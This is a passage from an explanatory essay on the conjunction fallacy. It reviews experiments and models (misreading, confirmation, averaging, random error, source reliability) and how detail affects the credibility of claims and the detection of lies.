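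Dulany and Hilton instead asked 61 people how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who had broken the conjunction rule, half said they had taken it to mean a bank teller who might or might not be a feminist. By this standard, only 26% of the 61 had committed the fallacy. But people answered after finishing the problem, and some may have picked the reading that justified their ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that between 20% and 50% of people take "bank teller" to mean that Linda is not a feminist.

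At the end of the medical questionnaire, Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only symptom or one among others. Sixty said one among others. Since the great majority of the doctors had committed the fallacy, the "only symptom" reading can explain very little of that result.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar check on the Björn Borg problem. They showed 56 students possible results of the final, written as strings of won and lost sets, and asked which predictions each result would fit. Almost all of them said that "Borg will lose the first set" fitted matches he went on to win as well as matches he lost, and that "lose the first set but win the match" fitted only when both parts were true. A different group had ranked the predictions, so the check shows how students normally read the words, but not how each person who made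 the error had read them.

The exclusive reading also poorly explains results from separate groups that each saw only one statement, such as the forecasters, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that "probable" is ambiguous even then.

### Percentages and counts

Tversky and Kahneman found their most effective remedy in the health survey. In this version, students estimated what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first.

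Some of the students who committed the fallacy may have thought the second question was about the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, but not all of them did. Their answers averaged 45%, while the average was 59% when the researchers put that other question to a different group.

Two small changes greatly reduced the error. One was to ask how many of 100 men fell into each group, instead of what percentage. The other was to ask for the number or percentage of men over 55 before asking about men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

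| Questions asked | Fallacy rate with percentages | Fallacy rate with counts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks; both | 65% | 25% |
| Heart attacks; over 55; both | 31% | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought counts encourage people to imagine individual men, which makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought counts work mainly because they remove the ambiguity of "probable". When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency", only one of the 55 paraphrases was non-mathematical, and none of the students committed the fallacy.

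To compare the explanations, they described 200 women like Linda and asked how many fitted each statement. The fallacy rate was 13%. It was 16% when they asked the same question after describing Linda alone, without giving the number of women like her. When they described the 200 women, said that Linda had been picked from them at random and asked for the probability that she fitted each statement, the rate was 67%. They concluded that asking "how many" instead of asking for a probability mattered more than mentioning a group.

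The results are less decisive than they look. Even the version without a number asked "how many of these women" were bank tellers, so it still made people think of a group. The ambiguity explanation also has trouble accounting for the health survey, because the version with a 65% error rate asked for percentages and never used the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves count "percentage" as a mathematical meaning. Replacing percentages with counts lowered the error rate by 40 percentage points, which a change in the meaning of "probable" cannot explain. Ambiguity may matter more in the Linda problem, which asks about one person. Part of the difference there comes from the response format, since people make fewer errors when they give numerical estimates than when they rank statements.

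In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued that judgments of frequency can be badly biased too. When they asked students to estimate the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers among women like Linda, most obeyed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups estimated one number each, the average for feminist bank tellers was higher.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer found a similar pattern with the seven-letter words. Separate groups estimated, on average, that a 2,000-word passage would contain 425 words ending in "ing" and 212 with "n" in sixth place. People who estimated both gave averages of 282 and 457, and only 26% of them broke the conjunction rule. The question contains neither "probable" nor "and", so the ambiguity of those words can't explain the error in the separate groups. Seeing both classes together seems to have helped.

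### The meaning of "and"

Hertwig had another explanation for the results with counts. "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means that some guests were friends and others were colleagues. "Bank tellers and active feminists" might similarly mean everyone who is either, a larger group than bank tellers. When Hertwig asked students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda, their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who judged the ambiguous phrase, 30% asked what it meant.

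Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which each person judged only one of the descriptions being compared. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would remove the conjunction error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. The experiments also differed in how many filler items, meaning other groups such as high school teachers, people judged alongside the description. The average estimates for 100 people like Linda were:

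| Description | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The clearer phrase made no real difference when there were filler items, as Kahneman had predicted, but it removed the error when there were none, as Hertwig had predicted. In the experiment with one filler item, the error appeared even with "feminist bank tellers", which doesn't contain "and".

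Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig had expected filler items to matter so much. Both came to think that these items encourage people to compare groups, but they disagreed about how this affects people's answers. Kahneman thought that comparison leads people to judge by resemblance, while a single description makes them think more carefully about its wording. Hertwig pointed out that adding five filler items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". On this view, a researcher can make the error appear or disappear by choosing the right filler items. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance.

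The clearer phrase "and are" had removed the error when there were no filler items, but it did not do so in the large replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, which also had none. The average estimate was 19.6 for "and are", 18.8 for "and" and 9.9 for bank tellers alone. This result counts against both Hertwig's explanation and Kahneman's idea that people read a description carefully when they see it alone. The James problem produced no error with either phrase, so it could not settle the matter.

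An average can hide a few people who misread the question. If 18% of people had taken "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group and answered 60, and everyone else had answered 9.9, the average would have been 18.9, almost exactly the observed figure. The result for "and are" is therefore more important, because that phrase is much harder to misread this way.

### How much of the effect remains

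Later researchers tried to rule out several misreadings within one experiment. In *The conjunction fallacy* (2004), Tentori, Bonini and Osherson included the option "A and not B" alongside "A" and "A and B", so people would have no reason to read "A" as excluding B. They also checked whether people took the combined statement to mean that both parts were true. Most did, whether the question was about probability or frequency, and many of them still committed the fallacy. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets and reminded people that both events had to happen for them to win, and again found frequent violations of the conjunction rule.

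Hertwig, Benz and Krauss renewed the argument about "and" in 2008. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two new experiments using the same method of checking how people read the word, and got results that contradicted the 2008 findings.

In *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a later review of the research, Tentori concludes that misreading somewhat inflated the original rates but that no control has made the effect disappear. Even with careful wording, the fallacy can affect more than half of judgments in a suitable scenario. Tentori is a party to the dispute, but the earlier experiments broadly agree with this conclusion. For Linda, the "whether or not" wording reduced the fallacy rate from 82% to 57%, and the bet reduced it from 85% to 56%. If these drops came entirely from correcting misreadings,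 misreading would explain about a third of the original errors. The share could be smaller, because both changes may also have helped people notice that one statement included the other, or larger, because neither change removed every ambiguity.

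## What people may be judging instead of probability

If misreading explains only about a third of the original errors, the rest need another explanation. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why someone who understands the question might still rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. People may judge how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, average the probabilities of the parts, or estimate probability in roughly the right way but make random mistakes. These accounts often predict the same answer about Linda, so researchers have looked for problems where they predict different answers.

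### Support from the evidence

Inductive confirmation is how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis, as distinct from the probability it ends with. If P(h | e) is the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e, then e confirms h when:

P(h | e) > P(h)

A claim can gain a lot of support and still be improbable. A positive test for a rare disease is strong evidence if it raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but the patient still almost certainly doesn't have it.

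Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argued that people who get the Linda problem wrong are typically making sound judgments of confirmation and reporting them as probabilities. Suppose that reading Linda's sketch changes the probabilities as follows:

| Statement | Before the sketch | After the sketch | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
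| Bank teller | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.4 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.001 | 0.01 | +0.009 | 10 |

The sketch makes "feminist bank teller" ten times as probable as before and "bank teller" less than half as probable. After both changes, "feminist bank teller" is still only half as probable as "bank teller". Anyone who reports the change in probability instead of the final probability will wrongly rank "feminist bank teller" higher.

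The tenfold rise comes from multiplying two changes. The sketch multiplies the probability of "bank teller" by 0.4. It also changes the share of bank tellers who are feminists, from 2% (0.001 out of 0.05) to 50% (0.01 out of 0.02), which is 25 times as high:

0.4 × 25 = 10

Crupi and colleagues proved more generally that if the evidence does not support B, but does support A on the assumption that B is true, then it supports "A and B" more than it supports B. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, note that this holds for six standard measures of confirmation, including the difference and (on a logarithmic scale) the ratio. For some of these measures, the result depends on the condition that the evidence does not support B. Suppose the sketch had raised the probability of "bank teller" from 0.05 to 0.50 and that of "feminist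 bank teller" from 0.001 to 0.02. The longer statement would still have the higher ratio (20 against 10), but the shorter one would have the larger difference (0.45 against 0.019).

Crupi and colleagues still regard the usual answer about Linda as a fallacy. The question is about probability, so a good judgment of something else does not answer it.

The confirmation account is close to the idea that people judge by representativeness, but it makes a more specific prediction. Nearly every woman owns black shoes, so Linda's description doesn't support the claim that she does. Adding "owns black shoes" to "bank teller" should therefore mislead few people, even though Linda is more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist.

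In 2013, Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested this prediction in four experiments. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes one in which participants learned that O. had a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: O. was an expert mountaineer, O. was an expert mountaineer and gave music lessons, or O. was an expert mountaineer and owned an umbrella. Most participants thought the degree was stronger evidence that O. gave music lessons than that O. owned an umbrella, but that owning an umbrella was more probable. Of the answers that broke the conjunction rule, 83% were the statement with music lessons and 17% were the one with the umbrella.

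The pattern was similar when participants had no background facts. They chose between M. being Swiss, being Swiss and able to ski, and being Swiss and having a driving licence. They considered the licence more probable than the skiing, yet 79% of the wrong answers were the skiing option. Because each person could choose only one statement, these results show which detail was more tempting, but not how often people would err if the umbrella or the licence were the only added detail. The results still count strongly against any theory in which a more probable detail always produces more errors. Tentori includes the source-reliability model of Bovens and Hartmann among those theories.

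Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) looked for the same relationship in another way in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. They gave 80 students and staff at an English university five problems, including Linda, Bill and the violinist. Participants rated the probability of each part and of the combined statement from 0 to 100, then marked on a scale how much the evidence strengthened or weakened each claim. On each problem, between 33% and 44% of participants committed the fallacy.

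In the three problems with a description, people who saw stronger support for the added detail rated that detail as more probable. But they did not rate the combined statement as significantly more probable, and were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. As predicted, people made more errors when they thought the description counted against the other part, such as Linda being a bank teller. In the two problems without a description, stronger support was associated with more errors, but only in the analysis that allowed for differences between individuals.

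Fisk and colleagues also considered whether support might cause the error only once it passes some level that varies from person to person. Among the 41 participants who had judged at least one added detail to be unsupported, 22% showed a pattern that fitted either this idea or a steady increase, the same share the researchers expected from chance.

These results weaken the claim that the error grows steadily with support. They count less against the 2013 findings, because Fisk and colleagues mainly compared added details that the evidence supported strongly with ones it supported somewhat less. The violinist problem compares a well-supported detail with one that the evidence hardly affects.

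Other critics have found cases that the account doesn't cover. Schupbach (2008), in *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?*, reported experiments in which people committed the fallacy when the conditions that Crupi and colleagues had set out didn't hold, and others in which the conditions held but people tended not to commit it. Defenders of the account dispute that interpretation. Jönsson and Assarsson (2016), in *A problem for confirmation theoretic accounts of the conjunction fallacy*, pointed out that people think "all sofas have backrests" is more likely to be true than "all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests", although the first statement can't be true unless the second is. These people are given no evidence about sofas, so it is hard to say what they could be confusing with probability. Confirmation may therefore explain the Linda problem without explaining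 every related mistake.

### Averaging the parts

A simpler possibility is that people take the average of the two probabilities:

[P(A) + P(B)] / 2

If Linda has an 80% chance of being a feminist and a 2% chance of being a bank teller, this gives 41% for both, when the true figure can't be above 2%. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed a more refined version that gives the less probable part a greater weight, w, between 0.5 and 1:

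w × (lower probability) + (1 − w) × (higher probability)

With a weight of 0.8, the estimate for Linda falls to 17.6%, which is still far too high.

A 1976 study by Wyer gives some reason to think that people judge a conjunction by roughly combining the probabilities of its parts. Participants read statements such as "persons rarely have Attribute A" and "persons usually have Attribute B", then estimated the probability of each attribute and of both together. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* reports that the estimates for both together correlated very strongly with the product P(A) × P(B) but were systematically higher. Jarvstad and Hahn compared the source-reliability model with simple averaging and with a model that Wyer had proposed, and found that Wyer's model fitted their data best.

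Averaging also explains a 1991 experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that is difficult to explain by representativeness. They combined statements about different people, such as Linda being a feminist and Bill playing jazz. Nobody can be more or less typical of that combination, because it does not describe one person. The fallacy was still as common as in the ordinary problems. It was also as common when people judged the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets, where the parts had the same probabilities as those in problems like Linda's. The confirmation account can explain the mixed problems, since the sketches still support Linda's feminism and count against Bill's jazz playing, but it has more difficulty with the aliens.

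However, an average depends only on the two probabilities, not on any connection between the events, so it should make no difference whether the man over 55 is Mr. F., who may have had the heart attack, or a stranger. But Tversky and Kahneman found that the fallacy rate halved when the man over 55 was a stranger. Averaging would also favour the mountaineer with the umbrella over the one who gives music lessons.

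Averaging also implies that everyone should commit the fallacy on almost every problem, because the average of two different numbers is always above the lower one. Nilsson and colleagues dealt with this by adding random error, which sometimes lowers an estimate enough to avoid the fallacy. But the error is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so the fallacy rate should still be at least 50%. Costello and Watts (2016) point out in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the rate can be below 10% when both parts are improbable.

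The most direct evidence against averaging comes from a problem about a runner. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 Stanford undergraduates about Peter, a college student whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. The students ranked several possible results for his next race, including finishing in under 4 minutes, running the second half-mile in under 1:55, and doing both. Of the students, 76% ranked doing both above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above each part.

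A weighted average can never be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. Random error could lift some answers above both, but it is unlikely to do so for almost half the students. A more natural explanation is that the students responded to the connection between the two achievements, since a very fast second half would explain how Peter beat 4 minutes. None of them ranked a time under 4:00 as more likely than a time under 4:06, so they had no general difficulty with finishing times.

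People rank a combination above both of its parts less often than they rank it above one. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* reports experiments in which about 50% of judgments put the combination above one part and about 17% put it above both. Averaging could still contribute to many ordinary errors, and Tversky and Kahneman thought it might do so when people receive each part's probability as a number.

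The confirmation account can allow for the double error. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a wheel numbered from 1 to 10, with one gambler betting on 2, 3, 4, 5 or 9 and another on 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Learning that the winning number is prime raises each gambler's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance that both win, which requires a 3 or a 5, rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A win for both therefore gains more probability (0.30) than a win for either gambler (0.25), but it remains the least probable of the three outcomes. Atkinson and colleagues expected many people to choose it as the most probable, although they had not tested this.

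### Random error

Costello and Watts think that people estimate probability in a sensible way, but make mistakes as they do it. In their model, a person recalls or imagines a number of cases and counts the share in which the event happens. Each time, there is a small chance, d, of misclassifying the case. An event with a true probability of P then receives an average estimate of:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

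Mistakes in counting raise people's estimates of low probabilities and lower their estimates of high ones. If 1 woman in 100 is a feminist bank teller, 99 women could be wrongly counted as feminist bank tellers, but only 1 could be missed.

If people misclassify 5% of cases, the earlier probabilities of 0.02 for "bank teller" and 0.01 for "feminist bank teller" lead to average estimates of 0.068 and 0.059. These averages are in the right order but close together, and any one person's estimates will vary around them. If each estimate comes from a separate set of 100 cases, the estimate for "feminist bank teller" will be higher about a third of the time.

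This version of the model can't explain why more than 80% of people get the Linda problem wrong. When both statements have the same error rate, the average estimate for "A and B" never exceeds the average for B, so the fallacy rate can't go above 50%. Costello and Watts therefore suggested that people make more mistakes with combined statements, because they have to decide whether each case meets two conditions instead of one. If the error rate for "feminist bank teller" is 9%, its average estimate becomes:

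0.82 × 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.098

That is above the 0.068 for "bank teller", and about three-quarters of people would now commit the fallacy. The model predicts the most errors when one part is improbable, the other is probable, and the combination is almost as probable as the improbable part. It also predicts more errors when the heart attack and the age belong to the same man, because that makes the combination more probable.

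The 5% and 9% error rates best fitted the results of an experiment in which people looked at 20 coloured shapes and estimated how many had a certain colour or combination of colour and shape. When a combination had a true probability of 10%, the average estimates were 19% and 17% in two versions of the experiment, close to the model's 17%. But when the true probability was 40%, people estimated about 50%, while the model gives 42%. Random error does not seem to explain all the overestimation.

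Costello and Watts also simulated the fallacy rates for ten scenarios from an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by an average of 3.9 percentage points, but for the problem with the highest real rate, 84%, the simulation gave only 66%. The match is less impressive than a prediction made in advance, because the program used the real rates as inputs and searched through possible probabilities for each combination.

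Another piece of evidence concerns a sum that must equal zero in probability theory:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If people make the same amount of random error on each estimate, the errors should cancel out when the estimates are combined. The combined result does average close to zero, even when the separate estimates are wrong. The weighted average model also predicts this, so we can't use the result to choose between the two explanations.

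The Bayesian Sampler, a related model described in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), explains the pull towards the middle without assuming that people misclassify anything. It treats a small set of remembered cases as limited evidence and combines it with a prior expectation. If x out of N cases match, the average estimate is:

(x + β) / (N + 2β)

Here β measures the strength of the prior. If β is 1 and none of 10 cases match, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero. With 5 cases, it would be 1/7, or about 14%. A person who thought of fewer cases for the longer statement could therefore give it a higher estimate. The model also predicts that repeated estimates of the same event will vary most when its probability is near 0.5 and less when it is close to 0 or 1.

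The violinist and Swiss results are hard to explain with the random error model, because the umbrella and the licence make the combined statements more probable and so should produce more errors. But Fisk and colleagues note that Costello and Watts have shown how their model can produce the observed pattern in some circumstances.

An experiment at University College London suggests that people's errors in judging probability are not purely random. Researchers asked 200 students questions such as whether they could ski or liked cigars, and used the answers to calculate the true probabilities for men and women. Other students then estimated these probabilities and judged how much knowing a student's sex supported each claim. They repeated the task 7 to 10 days later. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that the judgments of support were more accurate and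 more consistent over time than the probability estimates. The judgments of support also predicted whether the probability estimates would be too high or too low. A general pull of estimates towards the middle would not create this pattern, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that strong support was as common for improbable claims as for probable ones.

### Order effects and quantum models

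Some psychologists borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their models, answering one question changes a person's state of mind and so affects the next answer, an effect they call interference. *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which people have a 0.07 chance of judging Linda to be a bank teller if they consider that question first. They have a 0.84 chance of judging her to be a feminist, and if they do that first, the chance that they then judge her to be a bank teller rises to about 0.35. Multiplying the two gives 0.29 for the combination, well above 0.07. The model predicts more errors when people judge the combination before "bank teller" than after it, and an earlier experiment found this. But the model does not allow a combination to rank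 above both its parts, as it did for the runner. It also predicts that when one event causes another, people will rate the combination above the effect but not above the cause, whereas *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher) found the fallacy equally often for both. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) proved that ordinary probability models can produce the same order effects if they also let a question change the person's state of mind. The order effects are therefore evidence that earlier questions influence later ones, but not that quantum mathematics is needed to explain people's reasoning.

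### What makes a false story convincing

Suppose that a power fault disabled the warehouse alarm, but a speaker falsely blames a loose connector. The judge knows that a technician's van was outside that evening. The speaker could add that the technician changed the battery, which the van makes more likely. Or the speaker could add that the warehouse had a telephone, which is almost certainly true but has nothing to do with the van or the connector. The accounts disagree about which detail would do more to make the whole story seem likelier than the core claim alone:

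| Account | More helpful detail | Effect of averaging many judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The battery change, because the van supports it | The error remains |
| Averaging the parts | The telephone, because it is more probable | The error remains |
| Random error, equal for all statements | The telephone, because it barely lowers the probability of the story | The error disappears |
| Random error, greater for longer statements | The telephone, for the same reason | The error can become more certain |

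The numerical example illustrates the last row. The average estimate was 0.098 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.068 for "bank teller". One person would sometimes rank the two correctly by luck, but the average of a thousand people's estimates would almost always put them in the wrong order.

The violinist and Swiss experiments favour the battery change, so a dishonest speaker should gain more from details that fit what the judge already knows than from safe but irrelevant facts. The random error model may still help explain why the same person answers differently on different occasions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* takes a mixed view, in which people often use a weighted average but the error rate also depends on confirmation. None of the accounts requires the added detail to be true. Even if the technician never touched the battery, the van makes the battery change seem more likely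 to a judge who doesn't know that.

More thought would help if it made people classify cases more carefully or notice that one statement includes the other. Thinking longer about how well the story fits the evidence would not help someone who was already confusing support with probability. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, small payments for correct answers reduced the error rate in the Linda problem, and letting people consult each other reduced it much further, especially in groups of three. Discussion probably helps because one person who sees the inclusion can explain it to the others. Reminding people of the probability of each part has also reduced their overestimation of combinations, but giving them more experience with the separate parts has not.

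The order experiments also suggest asking the judge how probable a loose connector is before the speaker tells the rest of the story, so that the judge considers the core claim by itself.

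## When detail is a reason to believe the speaker

Outside an experiment, a claim usually comes from a particular person, and what that person says is evidence about how much to trust them. The explanations so far leave this out, because they treat the statements about Linda as having no particular speaker.

Bovens and Hartmann applied this idea to the Linda problem in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. If they are right, many people who pick the feminist bank teller are reasoning well about a source's reliability rather than misjudging a probability. Their model also gives a clear reason to sometimes believe a detailed speaker more than a vague one.

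### How a likely detail earns trust

Suppose a stranger makes claims about Linda. The stranger is reliable with probability r. A reliable stranger asserts every true statement and no false ones, while an unreliable stranger asserts each statement with probability a, whether or not it is true. The judge doesn't know whether the stranger is reliable.

Let U be the unlikely claim that Linda is a bank teller, and L the likely claim that she is a feminist. Before anyone speaks, their probabilities are u and l, and to keep the formulas short we can assume that the two claims are independent. The judge could come to hear U in three ways:

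- The stranger is reliable and U is true. The probability of this is ru.
- The stranger is unreliable and asserts U, which happens to be true. The probability is (1 − r)au.
- The stranger is unreliable and asserts U, which is false. The probability is (1 − r)a(1 − u).

To find the probability of U after the report, we add up the cases in which U is true and divide by the total for all three:

P(U | report of U) = u[r + a(1 − r)] / [ur + a(1 − r)]

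If r and a are both 0.5 and u is 0.1, this is 0.075 / 0.30, or 0.25.

Now suppose the stranger says both that Linda is a bank teller and that she is a feminist. A reliable stranger says both only if both are true, which has probability lu. An unreliable one says both with probability a². The same reasoning gives:

P(L and U | both reports) = lu[r + a²(1 − r)] / [lur + a²(1 − r)]

If l is 0.9, the result is 0.05625 / 0.17, or 0.33. The judge should therefore believe the stranger who says "feminist bank teller" more than a stranger who says only "bank teller". (Readers who look up the formulas in the 2009 paper by Jarvstad and Hahn will find a misprint. The numerator of the first equation has the probability of L where that of U belongs, which with these numbers would give a "probability" of 2.25.)

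The difference comes from how much the judge trusts the stranger. The judge starts with a 0.5 chance that the stranger is reliable. If the stranger says only that Linda is a bank teller, that chance falls to 0.17, because a reliable stranger would rarely have reason to say so. Hearing only that Linda is a feminist would raise it from 0.5 to 0.64, because a reliable stranger would say this 90% of the time and an unreliable one only 50% of the time. After both claims, the chance is 0.26. This is higher than 0.17, so the judge has more reason to believe that Linda is a bank teller than if the stranger had said only that.

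None of this breaks the conjunction rule, because 0.25 and 0.33 are based on different reports. Once the judge has heard both claims, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.338, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.331. The difference is the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist.

### When the speaker chooses details that fit

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that an unreliable source picks statements blindly. If the stranger added five details to the claim about the bank, each with a probability of 0.9, the judge should put the probability of the whole account at 0.80, up from 0.06 before anyone spoke. A source that picks blindly would assert all six claims only once in 64 times, so the length of a sensible story is by itself strong evidence that the source is reliable.

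A liar who wants to persuade someone doesn't pick details blindly. Suppose that an unreliable stranger still asserts U with probability a, but then always adds L because it fits Linda's description. The chance that an unreliable stranger makes both claims is now a instead of a², and the formula becomes:

P(L and U | both reports) = lu[r + a(1 − r)] / [lur + a(1 − r)]

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.0675 / 0.295, or 0.23. The detailed account is now slightly less credible than the bare claim, which was at 0.25. With five details that a liar would always supply, the figure is 0.16 instead of 0.80.

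This doesn't depend on the numbers. The new formula is the one for U alone, with lu in place of u. Write k for a(1 − r), and x for whichever of u or lu applies. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by x gives:

(r + k) / (r + k/x)

A smaller x makes k/x larger, so the whole fraction gets smaller or stays the same. Since lu can't be greater than u, under these assumptions the fraction can't be larger for the detailed account, whatever the starting probabilities. This holds even if L and U aren't independent, because P(L and U) then replaces lu and, by the conjunction rule, can't be greater than P(U).

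The detail doesn't make the core claim more probable either. Given both reports from this kind of stranger, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.237, also below 0.25. An honest stranger calls Linda a feminist only if she is one, while the liar always does, so the detail slightly lowers the judge's trust in the stranger.

Real liars probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. The table changes only how often an unreliable stranger adds the detail. For comparison, the bare claim is at 0.25.

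| How often an unreliable stranger adds "feminist" | Probability of "bank teller" | Probability of "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The detail makes the core claim more probable only if an unreliable stranger would add that detail less often than a reliable one, who adds it 90% of the time. These figures follow from the assumptions, not from measurements of how people lie. But they show that a judge would need to know how often liars supply details of the kind the speaker has given.

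Bovens and Hartmann set a similar limit on their own argument that coherence makes a story more credible. In one of their examples, one witness to a murder says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The coherence of these reports counts in the story's favour if each witness observed a separate fact, but counts for very little if the witnesses have had a chance to confer and make up a story. It adds nothing if the witnesses answer at random, or if the judge already knows that they always tell the truth. A single speaker who composes a whole account is much like witnesses who have conferred, because the speaker has made the parts fit together.

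### Whether people reason this way

Psychology students have some reason to treat an experimenter as an unreliable source, since psychologists sometimes deceive the people they study. Jarvstad and Hahn therefore tested whether the model could explain the usual errors. They gave the Bill problem to 60 Cardiff University undergraduates, asking them to imagine being told each statement and to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would believe it. Twenty students judged a likely statement, an unlikely one and the two combined. For another 20, the combination also included a second likely statement, and for the last 20 it instead included a second unlikely one, that Bill surfs for a hobby.

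The model implies that the extra statement should matter a great deal. With the numbers used for Linda, a second likely claim would raise belief in the whole account from 0.33 to 0.44, making the fallacy more common, and a second unlikely claim would lower it to about 0.08, making the fallacy less common. The fallacy rate was 60% for the ordinary combination, 60% with the extra likely statement and 45% with the extra unlikely one. The drop to 45% could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The students' ratings of the extra "likely" statement were also not reliably above 50 out of 100, so that half of the test was weak.

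The ratings gave the model little more support. The model accounted for 47% of the variation in how strongly students believed the combinations, about the same as Wyer's model at 48%. But it correctly identified which students would commit the fallacy only 50% of the time, no better than chance, while simple averaging was right for 62%. For the ordinary problem, it also predicted that the average student would believe the combination less than the unlikely statement, but the average student believed it more. Jarvstad and Hahn assumed that every student trusted the source equally, which may have hurt the model's performance.

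Jarvstad and Hahn (2011) tried again in three experiments, reported in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*. Adding statements again did not change the fallacy rate as predicted. People also did not commit the fallacy more often when the statements came from a reliable source, although the model implies that they should. But they could work out how reliable a source was from how likely its statements were, roughly as the model predicted.

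A simpler objection is that the Linda problem doesn't mention anybody who reports that she is a bank teller. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, in *The whole truth about Linda*, point out that the idea is even stranger for the medical problems, where the doctors would have had to imagine two forecasters predicting the patient's symptoms. The violinist experiment also counts against the model, because people found the more probable detail less tempting.

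The model does better when people know who is speaking. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, told people that a man named Michael had recommended a remedy for a bad cough. Michael was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and the remedy was either plenty to drink or valium. They did the same with five other topics. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was before and after learning who had made it, and others rated the speaker's reliability before and after hearing the claim.

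An expected claim raised the speaker's perceived reliability by about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1. A repeat of the experiment with a different group found a similar rise for expected claims, but the fall for unexpected ones was too small to be sure of. So people treat an expected claim as a sign that a speaker is reliable, even when they know little else about them. The gain is modest, but a liar can get it by saying what the listener already expects.

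Trust in the speaker also affected belief in the claim. A reliable speaker made the claim more convincing by about 1.8 points, while an unreliable one made it less convincing by about 0.7. Both effects were larger in the second group. The drop conflicts with Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source provides no information and should leave belief unchanged. People seem to think that some speakers are wrong more often than right. Collins and colleagues found that a rival model by Olsson and Angere, which allows a listener to treat a speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite, fit the results better.

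### Detail as a sign of honesty

Most people are bad at detecting lies, partly because they rely on useless signs, such as whether the speaker looks away. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis covering 24,483 people, whose average accuracy was only four percentage points above guessing. A better sign is how much detail a statement contains, and research on lying also offers evidence about which details liars tend to leave out.

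Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, give two reasons why honest statements should contain more detail than lies. Somebody who lived through an event can remember it, while a liar has to invent the details. Liars also know that an invented detail could expose them, so they may prefer to say less.

Verschuere and colleagues ran nine studies in which people judged true and false statements by how detailed they were or, in one study, by whether the statements could be checked. Some of the statements came from students describing what they had just been doing on campus. The honest students had walked around, while the liars had staged the theft of an exam and pretended to have spent those 15 minutes on ordinary activities.

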